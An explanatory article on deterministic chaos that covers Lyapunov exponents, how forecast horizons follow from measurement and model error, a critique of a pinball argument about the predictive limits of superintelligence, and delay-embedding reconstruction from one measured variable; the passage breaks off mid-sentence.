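# Deterministic chaos and forecast horizons: estimating Lyapunov exponents and embedding dimension from short time series

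## Chaos, Lyapunov exponents and why forecasts have a horizon

Deterministic chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour in a system that follows fixed rules without randomness and in which nearby states separate exponentially on average. Anyone who knew the present state exactly could in principle compute the whole future, but measurements always contain some error. Even a small error grows until the forecast is no more accurate than a guess based on the system's past behaviour. The forecast horizon is the lead time at which the error reaches a stated tolerance. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which very small errors grow. Researchers in meteorology, medicine, economics and other fields try to estimate this exponent, often from one short record of a single measured quantity.

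Much of the subject goes back to Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how vigorously the fluid turns over, Y the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, and started close to the state of no motion. After a first surge, the solution oscillated about a state of steady convection, with swings that grew slowly until roughly step 1,650. Then Y began to change sign at irregular intervals, after one, two, three or more swings. The heating is constant and the equations contain no random term, so the irregularity comes from the equations themselves.

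The values of X, Y and Z at one instant make up the *state* of this system. Its *state space* is the set of all possible states, here the points of ordinary three-dimensional space, and the state traces a *trajectory* through it over time. Exactly one trajectory passes through each point, so each state has only one possible future and the system is *deterministic*. Lorenz also started trajectories well away from the region where the motion had ended up, and they soon arrived there too. Mathematicians call such a region an *attractor*. Lorenz's has two lobes and no volume, since any small blob of starting states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its volume in one circuit of a lobe. Lorenz concluded that the attractor, which looks like a pair of merging surfaces, must really be an infinite stack of sheets lying extremely close together, because two trajectories can never merge.

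### The rerun from rounded numbers

Lorenz discovered that small errors grow before he had these equations. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates the discovery to 1959, in a much simplified model of the atmosphere with twelve variables. The three equations came two years later, when the meteorologist Barry Saltzman showed Lorenz a seven-variable convection model with one solution that did not settle down.

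In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (1993) recounts how he stopped a simulation to look more closely at part of it, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the computer. An hour later, after two simulated months, the new output was nothing like the old. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, but when he compared the printouts, he found that they agreed at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the place before that. The difference doubled about every four simulated days. It came entirely from rounding, because the printout gave only three decimals.

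This is *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, and it requires more than the growth of an initial difference. Lorenz compares two systems in which a difference of one unit grows to a hundred. In the first, which he counts as chaotic, a difference of a millionth of a unit also grows to a hundred, but takes longer. In the second, which he doesn't count as chaotic, a difference of a hundredth grows only to one. A more accurate initial measurement of the chaotic system therefore only delays the point at which the error becomes large.

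Lorenz's 1963 paper gives a general reason to expect this behaviour. A trajectory that stays in a bounded region must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, the system would then keep nearly repeating its past. So, leaving aside motions that are still dying away, small differences must grow in a bounded system that never settles into repetition. For the atmosphere, Lorenz concluded that "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method" unless present conditions are known exactly.

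Lorenz was cautious about applying this result to the atmosphere. Meteorologists do not usually think of the atmosphere as deterministic or as having finitely many variables, and nobody can be certain that it never repeats, since nobody has watched it forever. The argument also does not specify a time scale. He wrote that "very-long-range" might mean a few days or a few centuries. For an idealised system, he suggested running the equations from pairs of nearly identical starting states and comparing the results, which amounts to measuring how fast errors grow. He returned to the question in 1969 with a model of motions on many scales.

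### The largest Lyapunov exponent

Take two trajectories a tiny distance d(0) apart and let d(t) be the distance between them at time t. If d(t) grows roughly like d(0)e^(λt), then λ is the growth rate. On a real attractor the rate varies from place to place, and the separation cannot grow forever because the attractor has a finite size. The definition deals with both problems by shrinking the initial distance towards zero first and then averaging over a very long time:

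λ = lim (t→∞) lim (d(0)→0) (1/t) ln[d(t)/d(0)]

The reciprocal of the Lyapunov exponent, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). Because errors grow exponentially, the forecast horizon lengthens only logarithmically as the starting measurement becomes more precise.

The logistic map is simple enough to work this out by hand. It has one variable x between 0 and 1 and a rule for the next value:

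x' = 4x(1 − x)

*Chaotic time series* (Kugiumtzis, Lillekjendlie and Christophersen, 1995) reports that early computers used this rule to generate random numbers. Its output has the same autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with a shifted copy of itself) as pure noise, so the usual linear statistics show no pattern in it. The map is also closely related to Lorenz's equations. When Lorenz plotted each peak of Z against the next, the points fell on a tent-shaped curve. He idealised this curve as a rule that doubles any number M below ½ and replaces any M above ½ with 2 − 2M. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) gives the change of variable that turns this tent rule into the logistic map.

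The slope of 4x(1 − x) is 4 − 8x, so one step multiplies a very small error at x by |4 − 8x|. This multiplier is close to 4 near the ends of the interval and falls to zero at x = ½, so errors near the middle shrink. After n steps, the error is the initial error times the product of all n multipliers, so the exponent λ is the long-run average of ln|4 − 8x| along the trajectory.

A substitution gives that average exactly. Write x = sin²θ. Then

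4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

and each step simply doubles the angle. After n steps x is sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the starting angle, a formula that Angelidis and colleagues credit to the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. A small error in the angle doubles too, every time. Going back from angles to x multiplies the error by |sin 2θ|, so that

(1/n) ln[d(n)/d(0)] = ln 2 + (1/n) ln|sin 2θₙ / sin 2θ₀|

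where θₙ = 2ⁿθ₀. For almost every starting value the last term fades away as n grows, which leaves λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. An error doubles each step on average, and the Lyapunov time is 1/ln 2, about 1.44 steps. "On average" here refers to the logarithms. The plain average of the multipliers is larger, about 2.55, but errors compound by multiplication, and a few steps with a small multiplier undo a good deal of growth.

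This map has an exact formula for every future value, but its forecasts still have a horizon because the formula needs the starting angle, and any error in that angle doubles at each step.

### An error of 0.001, followed for ten steps

The table shows two runs of the map, one starting from 0.300 and the other from 0.301. The differences are calculated from the unrounded values, and the last column shows what the difference would be if it doubled steadily.

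| Step | Run from 0.300 | Run from 0.301 | Difference | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 | 0.128 |
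| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.8081 | 0.1809 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 | 1.024 |

The growth is uneven. At step 2 both runs are near ½, where the multiplier is small, and the next step shrinks the difference to almost what it was at the start. By step 6 the difference has caught up with steady doubling. By step 10 steady doubling would make it 1.024, which is impossible in an interval of length 1. The error has saturated. From then on the two runs are effectively unrelated, and their difference fluctuates around 0.41, the average gap between two values picked independently from the map's long-run distribution. The exponent describes only the error growth before saturation, while the error is still small compared with the size of the attractor.

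Ten steps are also too few to estimate the exponent accurately. Averaging ln|4 − 8x| over the first ten values of the run from 0.300 gives 0.61 instead of the true value of 0.69, even though the rule is known exactly and there is no noise.

### The full spectrum

A system with several variables has several exponents. Wolf, Swift and colleagues (1985), in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series*, define them by following a tiny sphere of starting states. The motion stretches and squeezes the sphere into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the long-run growth rate of one axis. In a chaotic three-variable system like Lorenz's, one exponent is positive, one is zero and one is negative. The zero exponent is for the direction along the trajectory, because two states on the same path, one slightly ahead of the other, neither separate nor close up in the long run. For the constants σ =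 16, r = 45.92 and b = 4, Wolf and colleagues computed exponents of 2.16, 0 and −32.4 in bits per unit of time, or 1.5, 0 and −22.5 in natural logarithms. With Lorenz's own constants, the largest exponent is only about 0.9 in natural logarithms, so exponents reported for the Lorenz system are hard to interpret unless the constants are given too.

A small error in the state, in a random direction, will almost certainly have some component along the direction of fastest growth. With the exponents just quoted, that component grows about 4.5-fold in one unit of time, while the neutral one keeps its size and the contracting one shrinks by a factor of around six billion. Whatever its initial direction, nearly all of the error soon lies along the fastest-growing direction and grows at the largest rate. Wolf and colleagues had to keep resetting their test directions to stop them all collapsing onto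 this one. The collapse also means that a forecaster needs only the largest exponent to describe how a typical small error grows.

### When a positive exponent means chaos

The rule x' = 2x also has an exponent of ln 2, but it is not chaotic. Its values grow towards infinity and the gap between two runs doubles along with them, so a forecast that starts 1% wrong stays 1% wrong. In bounded motion, trajectories that separate exponentially have to fold back on themselves, and as Wolf and colleagues describe it, the repeated stretching and folding destroys the resemblance between states that were once close. For the motion to be chaotic, the exponent must also belong to typical trajectories on the attractor. Small errors grow quickly when a pencil is balanced on its point, but the pencil is not chaotic just because it has one unstable state.

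Determinism also matters in practice because random numbers can produce a positive estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. If someone searches a list of random numbers for pairs of nearly equal values, the successors of each pair will be about as far apart as any two numbers on the list, because no value depends on the one before it. Treated as a growth rate, this jump in distance is positive and often large, even though no rule is making a small error grow. A positive estimate is therefore weak evidence of chaos until something else has shown that the series follows a rule. The series need not be perfectly deterministic, since no physical system is. Lorenz was willing to call a slightly random system chaotic if it would still look random with the true randomness removed.

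### From equations to a measured record

Someone who knows a system's equations can rerun it from a slightly different start, as Lorenz did by accident. This is impossible with only a few hundred readings of a temperature or a heartbeat, because the equations are unknown, the other variables were not measured, and the past cannot be rerun. But the record may contain near-repeats, moments when the system returned close to an earlier state, and these can serve as the second run.

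To estimate the Lyapunov exponent λ from one measured variable, the analyst first rebuilds the system's state from current and earlier values of that variable. The number of values used is the embedding dimension, and if it is too small, quite different states look alike. The rate at which close pairs of rebuilt states separate gives an estimate of λ. The analyst then checks whether the record is long and clean enough to support the estimate and whether plain noise could have produced the same number. If the estimate passes both checks, it can be used to calculate a forecast horizon for a given starting error and a given tolerable error. Finally, the analyst makes forecasts on data held back from the analysis to see when they actually fail.

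## Calculating a forecast horizon from an exponent

Suppose a forecaster knows a system's largest Lyapunov exponent λ and has measured its present state with an error δ. While the error is small, it grows on average like δe^(λt). The forecast horizon T is the time at which it reaches the tolerance Δ:

δe^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The horizon is the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the tolerance to the initial error. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2 per step. An initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 give a horizon of ln 100 / ln 2, or about 6.6 steps. In the two runs that started from 0.300 and 0.301, the difference first passed 0.1 at step 7.

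### What a better measurement adds

Measuring ten times more accurately divides δ by ten and lengthens T by (ln 10)/λ, or 2.3 Lyapunov times. This gain is the same regardless of the original horizon. In Lorenz's twelve-variable weather model, where differences doubled about every four days, the Lyapunov time is 5.8 days, so each additional correct decimal place adds about 13 days to the horizon.

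In the logistic map, each extra decimal digit of precision extends the forecast horizon by 3.3 steps. Angelidis and colleagues cite numerical experiments that found this gain for every extra digit the computer carried. They also proved that the exact formula for the map's future values does no better. If the computer carries m digits and the user needs k of them to be correct, the formula is reliable for about 3.32(m − k) steps, which is about 46 steps when m = 16 and k = 2.

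Loosening the tolerance has the same weak effect as improving the measurement. An error in λ can matter more, because T is inversely proportional to λ. If an estimate of λ is 20% too high, every horizon comes out 17% too short. A horizon of four Lyapunov times is then underestimated by 0.7 Lyapunov times, about the same error as from misjudging δ by a factor of two. A horizon of 36 Lyapunov times is underestimated by six, while misjudging δ by a factor of two still changes it by only 0.7.

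The formula assumes that errors stay small up to the horizon, that they grow at the average rate, and that the forecaster's model is perfect. The review *Predictability* calls the formula "too naive to be of actual relevance" for any realistic system, since real errors have a finite size and their growth rate fluctuates.

Because errors saturate, the formula becomes unreliable when Δ is close to the size of the attractor. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* therefore requires a tolerance that is "not too large". *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* warns that the largest exponent may play no role when the initial error is large, and in weather, where small errors grow faster than large ones, the horizon may stop lengthening however much measurements improve.

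### A test on Lorenz's equations

Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, provide an unusually clean test of the formula. They generated states of Lorenz's three-variable system at regular intervals and fitted a polynomial that turns each state into the next. To forecast, they applied the polynomial to the last state, then repeatedly to its own output. Their method, PolyProp, used data on all three variables with no measurement noise, which is far more than an analyst has with a record of one measured quantity.

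They scored each forecast by its *valid prediction time*, which is how long the forecast stays within a set distance of the true trajectory. They set this distance at 0.5 times the system's standard deviation. The choice of threshold makes little difference, since tightening it to 0.1 times the standard deviation shortens the valid prediction time by only ln 5, or about 1.6, Lyapunov times.

The best earlier methods in their comparison had a valid prediction time of 13 Lyapunov times. Schötz and Boers put the error of these methods during the first Lyapunov time of the forecast at between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ of the standard deviation. PolyProp's error over the same period was between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, and its forecasts lasted 36 Lyapunov times. With Δ = 0.5, the formula gives 13.1 Lyapunov times for an error of 10⁻⁶ and 36.1 for an error of 10⁻¹⁶. These values agree well with the reported times,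 but the test is loose because a tenfold difference in error changes the calculated horizon by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

A stricter test uses an initial error that is known in advance. Schötz and Boers ran a numerical solver for Lorenz's equations at very high precision, then ran it again from the same state rounded to 64 bits, the usual computer format with about 15 significant digits. Values in this system reach about 48, and neighbouring 64-bit numbers of that size are 2⁻⁴⁷ apart, so they took half this gap, 2⁻⁴⁸, as the rounding error. The standard deviation is about 14.8, which gives a predicted horizon of

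ln(0.5 × 14.8 × 2⁴⁸) ≈ 35.3 Lyapunov times

The measured average was 34.7. They repeated the calculation for 32-bit rounding and for Thomas' cyclically symmetric attractor, another chaotic system of three equations, each containing a sine.

| Case | Initial error | Horizon from the formula (Lyapunov times) | Measured valid prediction time (Lyapunov times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, best earlier learned models | about 10⁻⁶ of the standard deviation | 13.1 | 13 |
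| Lorenz, PolyProp | about 10⁻¹⁶ of the standard deviation | 36.1 | 36 |
| Lorenz solver, 32-bit start | 2⁻¹⁹ | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| Lorenz solver, 64-bit start | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 35.3 | 34.7 |
| Thomas solver, 64-bit start | 2⁻⁵² | 36.1 | 37.4 |

Going from 32-bit to 64-bit rounding makes the initial error about 500 million times smaller. The formula predicts a gain of 20 Lyapunov times for the Lorenz system, and the measured gain was 19.

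### Why there is no fixed number of Lyapunov times

PolyProp's longest regular forecasts of the Lorenz system lasted 105 Lyapunov times. For these, Schötz and Boers kept the data at 512 bits, or more than 150 digits, instead of rounding them to 64 bits. By the formula, 150 digits would allow about 345 Lyapunov times, so rounding no longer limited the forecast. A horizon of 105 Lyapunov times corresponds to an initial error of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Schötz and Boers think this error probably arose because they used no polynomial above degree 16, which left a tiny mismatch between the polynomial and the true rule.

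One special case supports this explanation. The solver that produced the data used steps of about 0.001 time units, and for Lorenz's equations each step is exactly a polynomial of degree 8. When the data points were one solver step apart, a degree-8 polynomial could copy the solver almost perfectly, and forecasts lasted more than 322 Lyapunov times. Two solver steps require a polynomial of degree 55.

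Angelidis and colleagues report a convention that no meaningful forecast extends beyond two or three Lyapunov times. For the Lorenz system alone, Schötz and Boers collected valid prediction times ranging from one or two Lyapunov times, for a neural network from 1992, to 105 in their own work. The exponent was the same throughout, but the initial error and the model error differed.

The convention is still a fair description of many real forecasts. A horizon of two to three Lyapunov times means that the initial error is between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerance, since e² is 7.4 and e³ is 20. If the tolerance is half a standard deviation, the initial error is 2.5 to 7% of the standard deviation, which is common for measurements outside a laboratory. With the same tolerance, an initial error of 10% gives a horizon of 1.6 Lyapunov times, 1% gives 3.9 and 0.1% gives 6.2.

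*Time-Lagged Recurrence* (2024) found that the Lorenz system as a whole stops being predictable after about two Lyapunov times. Its method uses near-returns to earlier states in a simulated record, which differ from those states by much more than a rounding error. A forecaster should therefore calculate the horizon from the actual measurement error and tolerance, and report both with the result.

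Schötz and Boers also added random noise to their data. Given enough data, PolyProp's forecasts lasted as long as those of a solver that used the true equations and started from the same noisy state. The error in the starting state limited both, so only a better estimate of that state would have made the forecasts last longer.

### Different horizons from different starting states

The exponent λ is an average over a very long trajectory, but a forecast covers only a short stretch of one. The growth rate over that stretch is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*:

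λ(t) = (1/t) ln[d(t)/d(0)]

Here d(0) is still very small, but t is the length of the forecast and no longer goes to infinity. The result depends on the starting state, so, as *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) notes, some areas of an attractor may be more predictable than others.

The logistic map shows the size of the effect. With x = sin²θ, an error δ in x is an error of δ/|sin 2θ| in the angle, which is 1.02δ at x = 0.4 and 5.0δ at x = 0.01. Both angle errors then double at every step, so a forecast from 0.01 has an error about five times as large as one from 0.4, and its horizon is on average 2.3 steps shorter. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, that difference is a third of the average horizon of 6.6 steps. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶, the average horizon is about 50 steps and the difference is only 5% of it. The starting state matters most when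 the horizon is short, because a long forecast averages over stretches of fast and slow error growth.

In the Lorenz system, *Time-Lagged Recurrence* found low predictability over short lead times in the region where the trajectory switches from one lobe to the other. The equations suggest that this is because errors grow quickly near X = Y = Z = 0, the state of no motion. In the fastest-growing direction, errors there grow at a rate of 11.8 per unit of time, compared with a long-run average of 0.9. A tiny difference therefore determines which lobe a trajectory goes to after passing near this point.

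Even Schötz and Boers's very long forecasts varied in length. In the setting that averaged about 36 Lyapunov times, 90% of runs lasted between 33 and 39, and the best lasted 42.6. Some of this spread may come from the training data, which also differed between runs.

A forecaster with a good model can estimate the horizon for today's state by running the model from several slightly different starting states and timing how long the runs stay close. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* reports that finite-time exponents can apparently describe the growth of fairly large errors as well as small ones, provided the calculation includes a threshold. Without a usable model, the forecaster has only the average exponent, which gives a typical horizon, and the actual horizon of some forecasts will be very different.

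### Errors from an imperfect model

A perfect model only magnifies the error it starts with. An imperfect model also adds a new error at every step, and the system's dynamics then magnify that one too. Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, derives the effect on the horizon. Let eₙ be the error after n steps, ε the largest error the model adds in one step, and L = e^(λh) the growth factor over a step of length h. Then

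eₙ₊₁ ≤ L eₙ + ε

Starting from an error δ and applying this n times gives

eₙ ≤ Lⁿδ + ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The sum in brackets is (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), which for large n is close to Lⁿ/(L − 1). Both terms then contain Lⁿ, and setting the total equal to the tolerance gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[Δ/(δ + cε)], where c = 1/(L − 1)

The model's errors effectively add cε to the initial error. For short steps, c is roughly the number of steps in one Lyapunov time. This estimate is conservative because it assumes that the errors of successive steps never cancel.

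For a model of the Lorenz system that moves forward in steps of 0.01 and makes an error of 10⁻⁶ of a standard deviation at each step, c is 110, so the model error counts as an initial error of 0.00011. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a measurement error of 10⁻⁴, the horizon is 7.8 Lyapunov times. Making the measurement ten thousand times more accurate would add 9.2 Lyapunov times with a perfect model, but it adds only 0.6 with this one. Once δ is well below cε, the forecaster has to improve the model to extend the horizon.

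Even a model with exactly the right equations can have this problem, because a computer solves the equations only approximately. Schötz and Boers compared their standard solver with a far more accurate one. When they used the accurate solver for both the true trajectory and the forecast, and rounded only the forecast's starting state to 64 bits, the forecast stayed valid for 35.8 Lyapunov times. When they used the standard solver for the forecast, this fell to 21.6. By the formula, the loss of 14.2 Lyapunov times is equivalent to starting with an error 1.5 million times larger. PolyProp, which was fitted to data from the accurate solver without being given the equations, produced a forecast that stayed valid for 35.6 Lyapunov times.

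Gross's formula applies only if the model has learned something close to the system's real rule. He also fitted a linear model to the Halvorsen system, another chaotic system of three equations. The model predicted each value from the 150 before it, with a one-step error of only about 10⁻⁷. The formula would allow a horizon of around ten Lyapunov times for that error, but the actual horizon was close to zero. The model predicted the next step very well by combining regular oscillations, but it could not reproduce chaotic motion. A small one-step error therefore doesn't guarantee a long horizon, which is a particular danger for models trained on short records.

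### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an article for the research group AI Impacts, uses the same logarithm in an argument about the limits of intelligence. Its example is a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two of them is 5 cm.

Imagine two balls travelling towards a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the disk at slightly different places, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle dθ. If the paths hit the disk at an angle θ from head-on, then db = R cos θ dθ. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, so the balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which is

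2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Heninger starts with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk may miss it. The horizon formula, with λ = ln 5 per bounce and a tolerance of 2 cm, gives 11.9 bounces. If the forecaster knew the starting position only to a thousandth of a millimetre, the horizon would be about six bounces.

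Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, not even "an arbitrary intelligence" with a perfect simulation and the best possible equipment. A superintelligence with better cameras or more precisely made disks might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but it would soon reach the same limit. Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalise the argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, where they define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, because reducing the initial uncertainty extends the forecast only logarithmically and some of the uncertainty is impossible to remove.

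The exact figure of 12 bounces is doubtful. Heninger appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more precise position makes the velocity less certain, but the principle barely restricts an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball that crosses the gap in a twentieth of a second, it allows a starting uncertainty as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would put the horizon at about 22 bounces. In practice, heat and the atomic roughness of the ball and disks would limit the forecast much earlier. But Heninger is right that a ceiling exists, because even a ten-million-fold reduction in the starting uncertainty adds only ten bounces.

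The step from limited prediction to limited ability is much weaker. Heninger writes that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also writes that professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. A player who can do this repeatedly doesn't need to predict the ball's thirteenth bounce, and would score the same whether the limit on prediction were six bounces or 120.

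An agent that can act during the motion can also control the chaotic part. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it before every bounce. In a nearly head-on collision, the uncertainty grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, where the machine measures again and corrects the path. It only needs to forecast one bounce ahead, however long the game lasts. Sensitivity to small changes even helps, because a weak push now has a large effect later. But to choose a push for its effect 12 bounces later, the machine would have to measure the ball's position to within an atom's width. If it stops correcting the path, the ball becomes unpredictable again within a few bounces.

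Other plans do not depend on the unpredictable detail. Knowing how often it rains is enough to decide to put a roof on a house, even without knowing which days next year will be wet. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not.

If the argument set a general limit on ability, it would also apply to people, who live among the same chaotic systems with worse instruments and slower calculations and still achieve a great deal. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence could do little more would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable or controllable in the world, and the pinball calculation has no bearing on that. The calculation does limit a forecaster who launches the ball once, may not touch it again and has to name the disk it will hit on the thirtieth bounce.

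## Rebuilding the system's state from one measured variable

A single reading rarely determines the state of a system. A pendulum at 10° from the vertical may be swinging left or right, and its later motion depends on which. A reading from a moment earlier distinguishes the two cases, because the change between the readings gives the pendulum's speed and direction. The earlier reading can therefore replace the unmeasured velocity.

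Lorenz's three equations work the same way. The first, dX/dt = σ(Y − X), rearranges to

Y = X + (1/σ) dX/dt

so anyone who knows X and its rate of change also knows Y. The second equation then gives Z:

Z = r − (Y + dY/dt)/X

Because dY/dt depends only on the slope and curvature of X, the value, slope and curvature of X together determine the whole state, except at the instants when X is zero. Three readings of X taken close together carry roughly the same information as these three quantities. An analyst who has only a record of X and does not know the equations can still infer that if X had nearly the same recent history at two moments, Y and Z were nearly the same at those moments too.

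### Delay vectors

*Delay embedding* represents the state at time i by a list of current and lagged readings:

(x(i − (m−1)τ), …, x(i − τ), x(i))

The embedding dimension m is the number of readings in the list, and the delay τ is the gap between them. Take the seven readings 4, 7, 9, 8, 5, 3, 5, with m = 3 and τ = 2. The first vector has to wait for the fifth reading, so there are three:

- time 5: (4, 9, 5)
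- time 6: (7, 8, 3)
- time 7: (9, 5, 5)

The readings at times 5 and 7 are both 5, but their vectors are far apart because the earlier readings differ. In general, N readings give N − (m−1)τ vectors, so 200 readings with m = 5 and τ = 6 give 176 vectors.

### What the embedding theorems guarantee

The mathematician Floris Takens wanted to know whether turbulence in a fluid comes from a strange attractor, which is an attractor with a fractal structure like Lorenz's. He had in mind experiments that recorded one component of the fluid's velocity at one point between two cylinders, the inner one rotating. *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (Takens, 1981) proved that such a record is enough in principle to reconstruct the system's state. Suppose the possible states form a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, and the measurement depends smoothly on the state. Then the map from each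 state to a list of 2d + 1 successive measurements is generically an *embedding*, which means that no two states share a list and the correspondence is smooth in both directions.

"Generically" means that exceptions exist, but an arbitrarily small change to the system or the measurement removes them. The variable Z in Lorenz's equations is an exception. Reversing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged, so a trajectory on one lobe has a mirror image on the other with the same Z. It is therefore impossible to determine from lagged values of Z which lobe the system is on, however many values are used.

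A chaotic attractor usually fills only a small part of the surface in Takens's theorem, and its dimension need not be a whole number. Its *box-counting dimension* D describes how the number of small boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink: halving their width multiplies the number by about 2^D. In 1991 Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli proved that almost every delay reconstruction is one-to-one if

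m > 2D

The intuition, from *Position* (2026), is that two sets of dimensions a and b almost never meet in a space of more than a + b dimensions. Two curves on a sheet of paper often cross, and nudging one only moves the crossing, but two curves in a room nearly always miss each other. A reconstructed attractor must not cross itself, so the space needs more than D + D dimensions. Lorenz's attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so m = 5 is sufficient. A smaller m often works, but *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (2026) notes that if m is too small, the reconstruction folds the attractor onto itself and gives nearly equal vectors to states that are far apart.

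An embedding also preserves the Lyapunov exponents. It stretches some small distances and shrinks others, but only by factors between two fixed positive limits, a and b. If d(t) is the small distance between two states at time t, the embedding changes ln[d(t)/d(0)] by at most ln(b/a). The exponent is this logarithm divided by t, so the effect of the change vanishes as t grows. Errors therefore grow at the same rate in the rebuilt space as in the original system, even though the rebuilt attractor may look different.

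These guarantees require conditions that no real record meets. The theorem assumes an infinite amount of noise-free data, as Rosenstein, Collins and De Luca (1993) point out in *Reconstruction expansion as a geometry-based framework for choosing proper delay times*, and it assumes that the system's rule stays the same throughout. Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016) add in *Stabilizing Embedology* that a reconstruction can keep distinct states distinct and still be poor. Two very different states may end up so close together that slight noise confuses them. The theorem also doesn't test whether a system is deterministic, since delay vectors can be built from random numbers too.

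### Too short and too long a delay

The choice of delay matters a great deal with real data, although almost any delay would work with perfect data and a large enough m. For a pure oscillation, plotting sin t against its value a delay τ later, with τ measured as an angle, gives an ellipse along the diagonal whose width is tan(τ/2) times its length. With 60 readings per cycle and a delay of one reading, the width is only 0.05 times the length. Noise a tenth as large as the signal is then about as large as half the ellipse's width, and it blurs the loop into a smear along the diagonal. With a delay of a quarter of a cycle, the ellipse is a circle, and the same noise barely blurs it.

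When a chaotic signal is plotted against a delayed copy of itself, the points lie close to the diagonal if the delay is short. Rosenstein and colleagues compared the x variable of the Lorenz system with pure noise. As the delay increased, the Lorenz attractor spread out from the diagonal, while the noise plot stayed the same size. By a delay of about 0.15 time units, the attractor had spread enough to reconstruct the system's state.

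A long delay causes a different problem, because a chaotic system magnifies small differences during the time between one entry of the vector and the next. Plotting each value of the logistic map against the next one gives a single hump, but plotting it against the value ten steps later gives 512. A record of 500 readings has less than one point per hump, so the plot looks like random scatter, even though each value still exactly determines the one ten steps later. Pecora, Moniz and colleagues (2006), in *A Unified Approach to Attractor Reconstruction*, describe this as undersampling a very folded surface and consider it unavoidable in chaotic systems when the data are finite.

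In *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, the guide to the TISEAN software package, Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber (1999) show that a poorly chosen delay can make forecasts worse. They predicted the output of a carbon dioxide laser from the values that followed similar past states. Four readings with a delay of one step should have been enough in theory, but the forecasts were as bad as with two readings. Three or four readings with a delay of four to eight steps worked well.

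### Rules for choosing the delay

The quickest rules use the autocorrelation, which starts at 1 for a lag of zero and at first falls as the lag grows. Some analysts take the lag at which it first reaches zero, and others the lag at which it falls to 1/e, or 37%. Rosenstein's method for estimating the exponent uses the fall to 1 − 1/e, or 63%, which comes earlier. For a pure oscillation these rules give the following delays:

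| Rule | Delay, as a share of one cycle | Width of the loop divided by its length |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to 1 − 1/e | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Fall to 1/e | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| First zero | 0.25 | 1.00 |

All three rules widen the reconstructed loop. In a chaotic system, a shorter delay also leaves less time for errors to grow between entries in the delay vector, so the 63% rule produces a narrower loop but more closely related entries. Rosenstein and colleagues found that an autocorrelation rule that suits one system often fails on another.

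Autocorrelation also detects only straight-line relationships, which is why it shows no pattern in the logistic map. In 1986 Andrew Fraser and Harry Swinney proposed using *mutual information* instead, which measures how much one reading reveals about a later one, whatever the shape of the relationship. The analyst divides the range of values into bins and counts how often a reading in bin i precedes one in bin j by a lag τ:

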